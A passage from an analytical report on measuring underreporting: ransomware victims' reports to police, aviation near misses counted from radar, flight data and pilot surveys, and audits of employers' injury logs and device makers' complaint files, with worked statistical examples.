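Leak sites leave out most of the victims who pay, but the FBI obtained a list that included them when it secretly gained access to the control panel of the ransomware group Hive in July 2022. Hive had targeted more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. For seven months, the FBI used its access to identify victims and offer them decryption keys. When the FBI announced the operation in January 2023, its director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023).

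The 20% figure is valuable because the victim list came from the gang's own systems, so it did not depend on victims coming forward or on the gang naming them. But the figure does not measure the share of breaches reported under any breach law. It covers victims around the world (Kochman, 2023, *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*), and many of them may have had no duty to tell the police. A hospital could have notified HHS and its patients on time and still counted among the 80% if it never contacted law enforcement.

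Wray also did not explain how the FBI matched victims to reports. The operation may have lowered the figure, because victims the FBI had already contacted had less reason to report. In one case, agents warned a university before Hive deployed its ransomware.

The FBI has since found a similar share in several operations, according to CBS News. Surveys give higher figures. According to Barnes & Thornburg (2026), FBI officials cite an IBM report that found 40% of ransomware victims involved law enforcement last year, down from 53%. Victims who hide attacks from the police are probably also less willing to discuss them with researchers, which may explain part of the difference.

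Hive's records also give an idea of how many victims a leak site omits. TechTarget reports that by October 2021 they contained 312 companies, 104 of which had negotiated with the gang and did not appear on its leak site. That December the site listed only 55 companies, according to Vumetric's *Hive ransomware enters big league with hundreds breached in four months* (2021), so negotiation cannot explain all the absences. The tracking service Breach House counts 208 victims that Hive published over its lifetime, at most 14% of the 1,500 it targeted. The FBI's decryption keys probably changed who paid in Hive's final months, so this share may not apply to other gangs.

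### Victims who pay before a gang lists them

The effect on an estimate depends on how many victims pay before a gang lists them and how often those victims report. Take the 100 listed clinics from the earlier example, 70 of which reported. If a share s of all victims pay and stay off the leak site, there are 100 / (1 − s) victims in total. If a share r of those who pay also report, the overall reporting fraction is

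(1 − s) × 70% + s × r

The table compares what happens if paying victims report as often as listed victims (r = 70%) and if they report much less often (r = 20%).

| Share that pays before listing | All victims | Missing reports if r = 70% | Missing reports if r = 20% | Reporting fraction if r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| 20% | 125 | 38 | 50 | 60% |
| 50% | 200 | 60 | 110 | 45% |
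| 80% | 500 | 150 | 350 | 30% |

If victims who pay report as often as those who don't, counting them leaves the reporting fraction at 70% but raises the number of missing reports. If they report less often, the fraction falls below 70% and the number of missing reports rises further. There is good reason to expect lower reporting, because victims pay partly to avoid publicity. An analyst who has only leak-site data should therefore present 30 missing reports as a minimum for these clinics and show how the total changes with s and r.

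The Dutch study by Meurs and colleagues offers some evidence on both. They linked police reports, the files of a leading incident response firm (which helps companies recover from attacks) and leak site listings from 2019 to 2022, and found 477 different attacks. The table shows results calculated from their counts.

| Company size | Listed victims that reported to police | Police-reported victims that a gang listed |
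|---|---|---|
| More than 250 employees | 10 of 19 (53%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |
| 51 to 250 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| 50 or fewer | 6 of 23 (26%) | 6 of 303 (2%) |

Gangs listed only about a fifth of the large and medium companies that went to the police, close to the share for Hive. They listed almost none of the small ones. Meurs and colleagues suggest gangs may leave out small firms to protect their own reputations. A search that starts from leak sites will therefore find few small victims, and small companies also seem to report least.

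Among the response firm's large and medium clients, unlisted victims went to the police about as often as listed ones (21 of 27, compared with four of five). This suggests that r is not especially low. But five listed companies are too few to be sure, and victims that hire professional help may report more often than those that pay quietly.

Meurs and colleagues also used capture-recapture to estimate how many attacks none of the three sources recorded. Including these, they put the total at 138 attacks on large companies and 219 on medium ones. At least one of the three sources recorded 41% of the attacks on large companies and 40% of those on medium ones. The abstract describes these percentages as the shares reported to the police, but police reports alone cover about 35%.

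These totals depend heavily on the choice of model. The alternative models the researchers tried put the number of unseen attacks on large companies anywhere from 72 to 169. Applying the simple two-source formula to police reports and leak sites gives only about 91 attacks on large companies and 113 on medium ones, which would mean that the police heard of 60%. For small companies, the estimate of unseen attacks has a confidence interval of 1,273 to 7,057, and the researchers call it unreliable. The matched records are better evidence of who reports than any of the modelled totals.

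### The pending American rule on cyber incidents

A new US rule could reveal some of the ransom payments that leak sites miss. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies in 16 sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and to report ransom payments within 24 hours. Companies would have to report a payment even if the attack itself was not serious enough to require a report, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which will run the scheme, estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

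The duties are not yet in force, so the absence of a CIRCIA report is not evidence that a company broke the law. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and later targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

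Companies that pay to keep an attack quiet will still have a motive not to report the payment. But prosecutors already trace ransom payments through the blockchain, the public ledger that records cryptocurrency transfers. If prosecutors can identify who paid, CISA could compare those payments with the reports it receives. CISA will also be able to issue subpoenas, and the proposed rule would make companies keep records of reported incidents for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

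Analysts will need to check whether and where each company was supposed to report. Small businesses are generally exempt, although hospitals and some other organisations may be covered whatever their size. A company may also skip reporting to CISA if it has reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

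## Counting aviation near misses with radar, flight data and pilot surveys

Radar records where aircraft flew, whether or not the pilots report a close call. Radar searches find many more close encounters than pilots report, although the size of the gap depends heavily on the distance analysts use to define a close encounter. Researchers can also survey a random sample of pilots instead of relying on those who volunteer reports.

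### What voluntary reports can measure

ASRS is NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United Airlines had an incident in October 1974 that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later, but shared the warning only within the company. The FAA started the reporting programme in 1975, and NASA joined in 1976.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details, merge several reports of one event into a single record, and warn the FAA or an airport about an urgent hazard. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing and destroy the original report. Even if a pilot files within the ten-day deadline, the FAA may find that the pilot broke a rule. It waives the penalty only for inadvertent violations, not for crimes, accidents or cases that show a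 pilot to be unqualified.

Confidentiality makes ASRS reports hard to check against other records. Without names, analysts cannot reliably link a report to a radar track, so they cannot use the matching methods that worked for workplace injuries. Also, fewer than 20% of the reports that ASRS receives enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so an event missing from it may well have been reported.

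The FAA advises against using ASRS data to estimate distributions or trends, because awareness of the scheme and motives for reporting differ so much between groups. It recommends using the data to identify hazards that deserve further study. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

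Other counts of pilots' reports have the same weakness. *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, a table of official statistics, lists 758 reports for 1985 and 102 for 2011, a fall of 87%. Over roughly the same decades, reports to ASRS rose from about 400 a month to several thousand. Both trends can be right because ASRS covers every kind of incident, but neither reliably measures how often aircraft nearly collide.

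Near-collision reports may have fallen because flying became safer or because pilots reported less. The share that officials graded as critical also fell, from 24% to 14%, whereas it would have risen if pilots had only stopped reporting minor cases. A general decline in reporting would fit these figures as well as an improvement in safety would. The same problem arose earlier, after the government fired three quarters of its air traffic controllers in 1981, when the FAA often cited a falling number of near-collision reports. The Congressional Research Service (1987) considered the reports a "somewhat suspect" measure of safety because they are subjective.

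### Searching position data for close pairs

Analysts can avoid that subjectivity by using position data. Radar tracks aircraft from the ground, and many aircraft also broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B. Software finds the closest approach between each pair of aircraft and counts the pair if that distance is below a set limit. Analysts often set separate horizontal and vertical limits, because aircraft routinely pass above one another.

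The best-documented example comes from Washington, D.C. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, then compared pilots' reports with several sets of position data. Its chairwoman presented the analysis to Congress (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

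Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 1.5 a month. The table compares that figure with the number of encounters in the position data. The last row comes from an earlier NTSB analysis that Michigan Public (2025) reported.

| Distance limit | Period | Encounters a month | Pilots' reports as a share of encounters |
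|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 | 2% |
| 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 | 27% |
| 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 2.2 | 68% |

Pilots seem to have reported almost none or about two thirds of encounters, depending on the limit. None of these percentages is a true reporting fraction, because nobody matched individual reports to individual encounters. Two pilots may have reported the same event, and some reports may describe encounters outside the limit. The 85 reports come from one airline programme, and other schemes received more. The two middle rows cover only helicopters on two routes.

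The last limit gives fewer encounters than the 500-foot limit, even though 1,500 feet sounds looser. One likely reason is that helicopters near the airport often pass under airplanes. A helicopter 300 feet directly below a jet is within 500 feet of it but fails the 200-foot vertical test.

The count also falls faster than simple geometry would suggest as the distance shrinks. If aircraft flew at random, the number of times one passed within a distance d of another would be proportional to the area of a disc of radius d, which is πd², so halving the distance would cut encounters to about a quarter. Near Washington, going from 1,000 feet to 500 cut the count from 4,067 to 348, or about a twelfth. We would expect this if routes, controllers and pilots were keeping aircraft apart. An analyst who has a count for one distance therefore cannot use a simple rule to estimate the count for another.

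Even official rates need checking. At the published rate of 65.6 encounters a month, 4,067 encounters would take 62 months, but the stated period lasts 86. The NTSB may have left out months with poor data. If all 86 months were usable, the rate of encounters within 500 feet would be about four a month instead of 5.6.

News reports often quote the count for the loosest limit without explaining the limit. That count was 15,214 encounters, or 1.6% of the airport's 944,179 commercial operations, and FLYING's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* called them all "near misses". Only 85 were within the tightest limit, or about one in 11,000 operations. (These are not the same 85 as the pilots' reports.) According to FlightGlobal, Homendy said in March 2025 that the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system", which could suggest that pilots had reported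 all 15,214 encounters. But the final report attributes the same monthly rate to ARIA, FAA software that searches traffic data automatically.

National counts of near misses also depend on the distance used to define one. Chris Sununu, who leads the airlines' lobby group, told a Senate hearing that there are "hundreds" of near misses "every single day", according to AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don’t Talk About*. By the loosest limit, this one airport had 13 a day, counting only those that involved helicopters, so hundreds across the country is easy to believe, but by the 500-foot limit it had about one every five days. Sununu did not give a distance, so his claim cannot be compared with any count of reports.

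Position data is most useful where pilots are least likely to notice the other aircraft, as with small drones. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University combined aircraft positions with data from a drone detector on the roof of a terminal at Dallas-Fort Worth. AIN's *Embry-Riddle Study Examines Drone, Aircraft Close Calls* (2023) reports that drones came within 500 feet of piloted aircraft at least 24 times in three years, among nearly 460,000 drone flights. The true number may be higher, since a detector can only count the drones it picks up.

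Instruments also miss some encounters. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Ground receivers near Reagan National picked up about 15 of these orders a month. But TCAS does not issue them to an airplane descending below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms near the ground. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and the jet's crew never received an order to climb. A risk map based only on TCAS orders would have shown nothing where the accident happened. A search that relied on ADS-B would also have missed the encounter, because the helicopter was not broadcasting its position, although radar did track it.

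### Why the data near Washington went unused

The FAA already had most of this information before the accident. Its radar data could have revealed the close encounters, but the agency had not used the data to count them. ARIA's results were available to the programme through which the FAA and airlines share safety data, but nobody there was actively monitoring them. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had its own pilots' reports and some TCAS data but no access to the radar measurements.

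The Army knew even less, since no pilot in the helicopter's brigade had filed a hazard report for any reason in the year before the accident. Yet Price (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that 49% of helicopters on the route had exceeded its altitude limit at least once. Investigators found little fear of punishment among the brigade's pilots, so the usual explanation for underreporting does not fit well. The NTSB recommended that the Army survey its pilots to find out why they do not report.

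The ARIA software flagged events automatically, but FAA reviewers decided how to classify them. It generated 874 preliminary reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally look for pilots' reports of the same event. A regional safety manager acknowledged that reviewers could differ in how likely they thought a collision was. Automatic detection removed the pilot's decision to report, but a reviewer's classification could still hide an event just as completely.

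Better counts might not have been enough, since controllers at the airport had identified the danger without a complete count of encounters and the FAA did not act on their proposals. After a near collision in 2013, near the site of the later accident, they proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules used that word for places on the ground.

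Some people who could have acted never learned that they were involved. If a helicopter without TCAS triggers an avoidance order from an airliner's TCAS, the helicopter's pilot may not know that anything happened. One operator changed its procedures after finding out that its helicopters had been triggering these orders. At the Senate hearing, the head of the airports' trade association made a similar complaint, saying that airlines and controllers sometimes withhold safety information from airports because public records laws could force its release.

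The NTSB's recommendations in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* include an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of these encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved. The definition would help most in estimating underreporting. With a fixed distance, analysts could compare airports and years, and could more easily distinguish a pilot's failure to report from a disagreement about what counts as a close encounter.

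### Recorded errors after the FAA automated detection

The FAA calls it an operational error when an air traffic controller's mistake lets aircraft get closer than the required minimum distance. For years, the FAA relied on controllers and their managers to report these errors at many of its facilities, and some managers covered them up. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that managers at the radar facility for Dallas-Fort Worth "routinely and intentionally" misclassified controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as non-events. The FAA removed the two top managers and sped up the installation of TARP, software that uses radar data to detect when aircraft get too close, according to AIN's *Washington Report* (2008).

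Recorded errors then rose by more than 50% between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Audit Reports*. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting through new voluntary and automated programmes. The inspector general partly disagreed, finding that actual errors had also increased, and noted that the FAA had no accurate baseline for the total number of separation losses.

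The most serious errors are harder to overlook, so their count is a rough check on whether errors became more common. The DOT Office of Inspector General told the Senate that cases in which aircraft barely avoided a collision rose from 37 in 2009 to 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011. If all errors had become 50% more common in the first year, we would expect about 56 serious ones in 2010. The lower count of 43 suggests that part of the rise came from detecting more minor errors, but the evidence is weak because counts this small vary a lot by chance. Chance alone would produce a change as large as the one from 37 to 55 about 6% of the time.

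The FAA could have avoided much of this argument by running the new software on radar recordings from before its introduction. This would have shown how much the number of errors had changed between the two years and, when compared with the old reports, how many errors controllers had failed to report. Other regulators should keep their old raw data when they introduce automatic detection. Otherwise they will not know whether the first big increase reflects better detection or more errors.

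Automatic detectors also flag events that do not matter. Controllers' screens carry a separate warning for possible collisions. Homendy cites a study of 607 of these warnings, which estimated that 81–87% were nuisance alerts. Many were so brief that the conflict had already passed. In the 30 minutes before the Washington collision, the warning was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. An analyst who treats every alert as a reportable event will greatly overestimate how many reports are missing.

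### Comparing flight recorders with crew reports

Many airlines routinely download data from their aircraft's recorders and search it for flights that exceeded set limits. This is called flight data monitoring, and it covers events involving only one aircraft, such as descending too fast. Airlines can also use it to calculate a reporting fraction directly, because they know which crew flew each flight and can check whether that crew filed a report.

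Suppose an airline asks pilots to report every approach in which the aircraft descends faster than a certain rate near the ground. Over 20,000 flights, software that checks the flight recorder data flags 250 approaches. Analysts find that 50 of these came from faulty readings. Pilots reported 60 of the remaining 200, so the reporting fraction is 30%. Capture-recapture is unnecessary because the reporting rule uses the same limit as the software, and a working recorder captures every approach that exceeds it.

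Crews might also report 20 fast descents for which the recorder shows nothing unusual. These reports are worth checking before discarding, because a sensor may have failed or the crew may have misjudged the rate. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance. If a rule requires a report only above a certain drop, crews acting in good faith will fail to report some events that met the threshold and will report some that did not.

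The 30% may not apply to other kinds of event. Pilots know that the recorder will reveal a fast descent, so they have less to lose by reporting it. They may be more reluctant to report a mistake that no instrument would record.

Outsiders will usually struggle to repeat the comparison because airlines treat recorder data as proprietary, and only operators that join the FAA's sharing programme contribute to its pooled analyses. Reviews can also be slow. PSA often reviewed TCAS orders several months after they happened, when the other aircraft might already be hard to identify.

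Informa Markets' *The U.S. system of flight separation* describes how an industry and government group used pooled data to plot simulated traffic conflicts over three years around 50 of the country's busiest airports. Simulation lets researchers apply one standard to every flight, including those by small aircraft that carry no warning system.

### Asking a random sample of pilots

Some events leave no trace in any recording and can be counted only by asking pilots about them. NASA tried this with a large pilot survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). The survey was appealing because it could show the effects of safety changes sooner than accident rates could. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that fatal airline accidents are so rare that changes in the accident rate may take years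 to show whether a new rule or device has worked.

NASA's team chose the survey questions by consulting existing safety databases, ASRS analysts and focus groups that included 37 airline pilots. The survey asked pilots how much they had flown in the previous 60 days and how often they had experienced various events. It therefore recorded both event counts and exposure, whereas ASRS collects only reports. Because the researchers approached the pilots, the results did not depend on which pilots chose to submit reports.

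To turn answers into a number of events, an analyst has to allow for several pilots seeing the same one. If the survey reaches a fraction f of all pilots, and w pilots notice the average event, then

events = events described in the survey / (f × w)

Suppose one pilot in 20 takes part in the survey, respondents describe 60 near collisions, and an average of three pilots notice each one. The estimated total is 60 / (0.05 × 3) = 400. If pilots filed reports on 40 of these, the reporting fraction is 10%. But if an average of only two pilots notice each near collision, the estimate rises to 600 and the fraction falls to about 7%. An analyst can ask respondents who else was present to better estimate w, the average number of pilots who notice each near collision.

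In 2007 NASA refused to give journalists the survey's results, partly because releasing them might damage public confidence in airlines. It released an edited version only after Congress held a hearing. The National Academies later examined the data and found implausible answers about how much pilots had flown and how many events they had seen.

Implausible answers distort estimates most when events are rare. Suppose 50 of 5,000 pilots surveyed report one event each. If one more pilot enters 50 by mistake, the estimated number of events doubles. In NAOMS, 161 pilots reported a total of 541 inadvertent landings without clearance at airports with a working control tower. That is an average of more than three each within 60 days, which is hard to believe for such a basic mistake.

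Surveys are still usable despite these problems. An analyst can report the share of pilots who experienced an event at least once. In the example, one careless answer would raise that share only from 50 to 51 in 5,000, though the measure loses information about repeated events. Interviewers can also query an unlikely number while the pilot is still on the phone. The National Academies' criticism is a strong reason to distrust NAOMS's rates for rare events, but a weaker one to distrust the survey method.

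### What instruments cannot record

Two aircraft can pass close together without anyone being in danger. Near Washington, pilots often had the other aircraft in sight and had agreed to stay clear of it, which the rules allow. The NTSB notes that such encounters can be close without giving the pilots a reason to report. Radar does not show whether a pilot had seen the other aircraft, so some of the apparent underreporting consists of flights that went as planned.

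Instrument data also show little about causes. According to AIN's *DOT Report* (2013), about half of the actual or potential losses of separation that controllers reported had an "unknown" cause, and software that only measures distance would not identify it. Pilots' reports near Washington did describe causes, including poor radio communication, helicopters flying too high and the strain on controllers doing two jobs at once. Investigators later found all three in the accident.

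Sometimes neither radar data nor pilot reports can show why an event happened. Before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". Investigators learned this from the helicopter's cockpit voice recorder. If the aircraft had narrowly missed each other, radar would have recorded only a close pass, and the crew could not have reported an instruction they never heard.

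Other mistakes, such as landing on an empty runway without clearance, produce a normal radar track. A hazard that has not yet caused an incident leaves no track. In 2023 ASRS analysts passed on a warning about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. A regulator that had replaced pilots' reports with automatic capture could not have detected the problem until someone took a wrong turn.

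## Auditing company records for unfiled reports

Few industries have anything like radar to check reports against, but companies keep payroll records, repair logs and other files for their own purposes, and these can describe events they never reported. In a records audit, an outside inspector reads these files, works out which events the company should have reported, and compares them with what it filed. An audit can show exactly which reports are missing and sometimes why, but it takes a lot of work and relies mostly on what the company wrote down.

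### The steps of an audit

OSHA published a detailed procedure for a campaign against inaccurate injury logs that ran from 2009 to 2012. Under OSHA's *Injury and Illness Recordkeeping National Emphasis Program* (2010), once the agency had chosen a worksite, the inspector had to:

1. Obtain the injury logs for two years and a list of everyone who worked there, including part-time and seasonal staff.
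2. Choose whose records to read. This meant everyone at sites with up to 100 employees, every second person at sites with 101 to 250, and every third person at larger ones.
3. Collect those employees' medical, insurance, payroll and absence records, along with any first-aid logs, accident reports, lists of people on alternate duties, and disciplinary records that mentioned injuries.
4. Rebuild the log from these files, deciding for each injury whether the rules required an entry.
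5. Compare the rebuilt log with the employer's, noting missing injuries, injuries in the wrong category and entries that the rules did not require.
6. Interview the person who kept the log, managers, first-aid staff and at least 10 to 20 workers, depending on the size of the site.

An inspector should start from the list of employees, because an inspector who starts from the log can only check the injuries that the employer entered. Each file can also supply information missing from the others. If the payroll shows an unexplained absence, the inspector should interview the absent worker. If the company sends injured workers to an outside clinic, the inspector should read the clinic's files too.

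Inspectors reviewed injuries from 2008 and 2009 but chose employees from the 2008 list, so they would have missed injuries to anyone hired in 2009 unless they widened the search.

### Choosing which companies to audit

An auditor who chooses companies at random can use the results to estimate how many reports are missing across the industry. Targeting suspicious companies usually finds more violations for the same effort, but it does not show how common violations are elsewhere. Stratified sampling can do both. The auditor divides companies into groups, samples some groups more heavily, and gives each audited company a weight equal to the number of companies it represents.

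Suppose that an industry has 1,000 plants and 100 of them look suspicious. The auditor picks 50 plants at random from each group.

| | Suspicious plants | Other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the industry | 100 | 900 |
| Plants audited | 50 | 50 |
| Missing reports found | 150 | 25 |
| Weight of each audited plant | 2 | 18 |
| Estimated missing reports | 300 | 450 |

The weighted estimate for the industry is 750 missing reports. Without weights, the auditor would have found 175 missing reports at 100 plants and wrongly estimated 1,750 for the industry. Most of the missing reports in the weighted estimate are at plants that did not look suspicious, even though those plants have fewer on average. But every missing report found at an ordinary plant adds 18 to the total, so a few chance discoveries can change the estimate considerably.

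### How many files to read

If 5% of files hide an unfiled event, a random file has a 95% chance of looking clean, and n random files have a 0.95ⁿ chance of all looking clean. For 59 files, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An auditor who reads 59 files therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one unfiled event. For a different share p, the number of files needed is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

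By the same calculation, a clean audit can leave many unfiled events undetected. If 300 random files contain no unfiled events, the true share of files with one could still be about 1%, because a sample of that size would miss them all about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a company with 50,000 files, that would be about 500 unfiled events.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every unfiled event in the files she reads. If she misses half of them, she needs 119 files instead of 59, and 300 clean files rule out only shares above about 2%.

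The figures also hold only if the files are independent, and files from the same company rarely are. If one clerk misunderstands the rules, many of that company's files will contain the same error. To allow for this, an auditor who reads m files at each company can divide the total number of files by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ measures how alike files from one company are, from 0 to 1. With ten files from each of 30 companies and a ρ of 0.2, the 300 files give only as much information as about 107 independent ones, and the share that a clean result cannot rule out rises from 1% to about 2.8%. For an estimate of the whole industry, it is therefore usually better to spread the same number of files across more companies.

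### OSHA's audits of injury logs

OSHA has used random audits to check the injury data it collects from employers in hazardous industries. A contractor's analysis for OSHA (2006) covers the audits of 2003 records. The agency listed 124,989 worksites with at least 40 employees, sorted them by industry, region and size, and picked 398 at regular intervals so that the sample would resemble the full list. It then dropped sites in states that did not take part and sites that had not returned usable data, and ended up with 251 usable audits.

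The headline figure, 92.4%, is the share of worksites that kept accurate records, not the share of injuries that employers recorded. The auditors found 747 recordable injuries and illnesses, and employers had left 81 of them (10.8%) off their logs. Employers had logged another 62 in too mild a category, as cases without days away from work, restricted duties or a job transfer. These figures describe only the audited sites, because the analysts did not weight them to represent the industry.

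The test's leniency partly explains why so many worksites passed. A site counted as accurate unless a statistical test indicated that it recorded less than 95% of its cases. The auditors found an average of only three cases per site, so the test could detect only large failures. For example, an employer that usually records 95% of injuries would miss at least one of three injuries about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), so a test at the usual 5% level would not fail a site that left out one of three. The results for the opposite error suggest the same leniency. Employers at 44 sites had logged injuries that they did not need to, but only ten of those sites failed the test for it.

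Employers made 86 of these unnecessary entries and left out 81 required ones. The logs therefore had about 752 entries for 747 recordable cases, and an auditor who compared only the totals would have found no underreporting.

Four worksites also accounted for 20 of the 81 omissions. A regulator could correct much of the problem by finding a few bad record-keepers, but a random sample of 251 will include few of them. The sample could also have missed some of the worst record-keepers, because a site that ignored OSHA's survey could not be chosen for an audit.

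OSHA's audits found less underreporting than the matching of compensation claims in Washington State, where employers reported about 70% of eligible lost-time claims to the government's survey. Of the 258 injuries and illnesses with days away from work that OSHA's auditors found, employers had logged 93% in some form and at most 85% in the right category. The audits and the claims matching covered different employers and years, and the Washington figure also includes employers' mistakes in filling in the survey. But OSHA's auditors worked mainly from files that the employer gave them, which probably explains part of the difference.

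### The GAO's 2009 review

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) made that reliance on employers its main criticism. Worker interviews were the audits' only source of information other than the employer, but OSHA let inspectors decide whether to conduct them. Inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of the 753 audits of records from 2003 to 2005. In 72% of the audits with interviews, they spoke to fewer workers than the procedure recommended.

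The audits also came too late for interviews to be much use. OSHA spent a year collecting the data and up to nine more months on the audits, so an inspector might ask in the autumn of 2009 about an injury from January 2007. By then many workers had left, and others had forgotten. Some inspectors said they rarely learned of unrecorded injuries from interviews. The delay is as good an explanation for this as accurate recording, but an agency could easily conclude that few injuries were missing.

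OSHA had also not revised its list of hazardous industries since 2002, so auditors could not pick worksites in eight industries that had later qualified, including amusement parks and industrial laundries.

GAO then surveyed a random sample of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat injured workers. Fifty-three percent said company officials had pressed them to play down injuries or illnesses. More than a third said company officials or workers had asked for treatment that was inadequate but would keep an injury off the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker from one provider to another until somebody certified that first aid was enough, which an audit would probably not catch.

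GAO did not have access to employers' records, so it could not estimate how many injuries the audits had missed. Its review gives good reason to treat the 92.4% figure as too favourable, but doesn't provide a better one. OSHA accepted all the recommendations, including requiring inspectors to interview workers and to choose substitutes for those who were unavailable.

### The national emphasis programme

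On 30 September 2009, OSHA began the campaign whose procedure appears above. It initially targeted worksites that reported low injury rates in industries where rates were usually high. ISHN's *Employee interviews to be part of OSHA's recordkeeping scrutiny campaign* (2009) reported that OSHA planned about 300 inspections in a year. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group, obtained OSHA's data and counted 142 inspections in the first ten months. According to PEER's *OSHA Job Safety Record Initiative Implodes* (2010), inspectors found recordkeeping violations at 55% of the sites. More than a third of the inspections were in Oregon, and only one in five of the inspected businesses had more than 100 workers.

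In September 2010, OSHA shifted its focus to factories with reported rates slightly below the cutoff for its main inspection list, because it suspected that some employers were keeping their rates just under that level. According to Eric Conn, a lawyer whose firm advises employers, OSHA reported to Congress that the original version of the programme had produced about 40% more violations and 60% more in penalties than the revised one. The programme cost about $1 million and ended in 2012.

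The decline is surprising because manufacturers had done worse than other employers in the first round, so focusing on factories should have increased the number of violations. It suggests that a very low reported rate was a better sign of missing injuries than a rate just under the cutoff. The evidence is weak, however, because employers also had a year of publicity in which to correct their logs.

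PEER thought that the programme had found widespread violations despite poor design, while Conn thought that it had failed to find the deliberate abuse OSHA expected. Both could be right, because a violation at more than half of the sites need not mean that employers hid many injuries or did so on purpose. A plant with 100 recordable injuries and a 99% chance of logging each one still has a 63% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and an inspector who reads every file would then find a violation.

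For the same reason, the 55% is not evidence that recordkeeping had deteriorated since the 2003 audits, when under 8% of sites failed. The earlier audits covered randomly chosen sites and allowed a few errors, while the later ones covered sites that looked suspicious and counted any violation. In a review from the late 1980s, GAO described two studies in which about a quarter of employers had underrecorded, but warned that none of the studies gave a reliable national estimate.

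Fagan and Hodgson (2017) write in *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses* that one aim of the programme was to identify the extent of the problem. The programme's design was poorly suited to this aim. OSHA could have produced a national estimate as well as a list of violators by adding a few dozen randomly chosen worksites from outside the target group and weighting the results.

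### Complaint files at device manufacturers

The FDA uses a similar approach to find device reports that manufacturers never filed. Manufacturers must keep complaint files and decide whether each complaint describes a reportable event. An FDA inspector can read the complaints that a company decided not to report and check its reasons. If a hospital wrote that a pump stopped and a patient needed emergency treatment, and the company closed the complaint without filing, the inspector has probably found a missing report. The FDA can then cite the company in a public warning letter.

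Warning letters can show how a company went wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate the share of reports missing across the industry. Inspectors do not choose companies or complaints at random, and a letter may describe only a few examples. A random sample of the unreported complaints would be more informative.

When few complaints are reportable, a low error rate among the ones a company dismissed can hide a serious reporting failure. Suppose a manufacturer received 12,000 complaints in a year and correctly reported 300 of them. An inspector reads a random 200 of the other 11,700 and finds four, or 2%, that the company should have reported. If that 2% rate holds for all 11,700, the company failed to report 234 complaints, which means it reported only 300 of the 534 it should have, or 56%.

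Four cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 64 to 590 missing reports, which corresponds to a reporting fraction between 34% and 82%. The inspector could get a more precise estimate by searching the complaints for words such as "hospital" or "burn", sampling the matches more heavily, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

Inspectors also need to check records outside the complaint file, because staff may not have treated a customer's call as a complaint. Becton Dickinson, for instance, said it had found its late reports by reviewing service records. Inspectors can sample repairs, returns or refunds and check whether each one that involved a malfunction was recorded as a complaint and, where necessary, reported.

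### What audits miss

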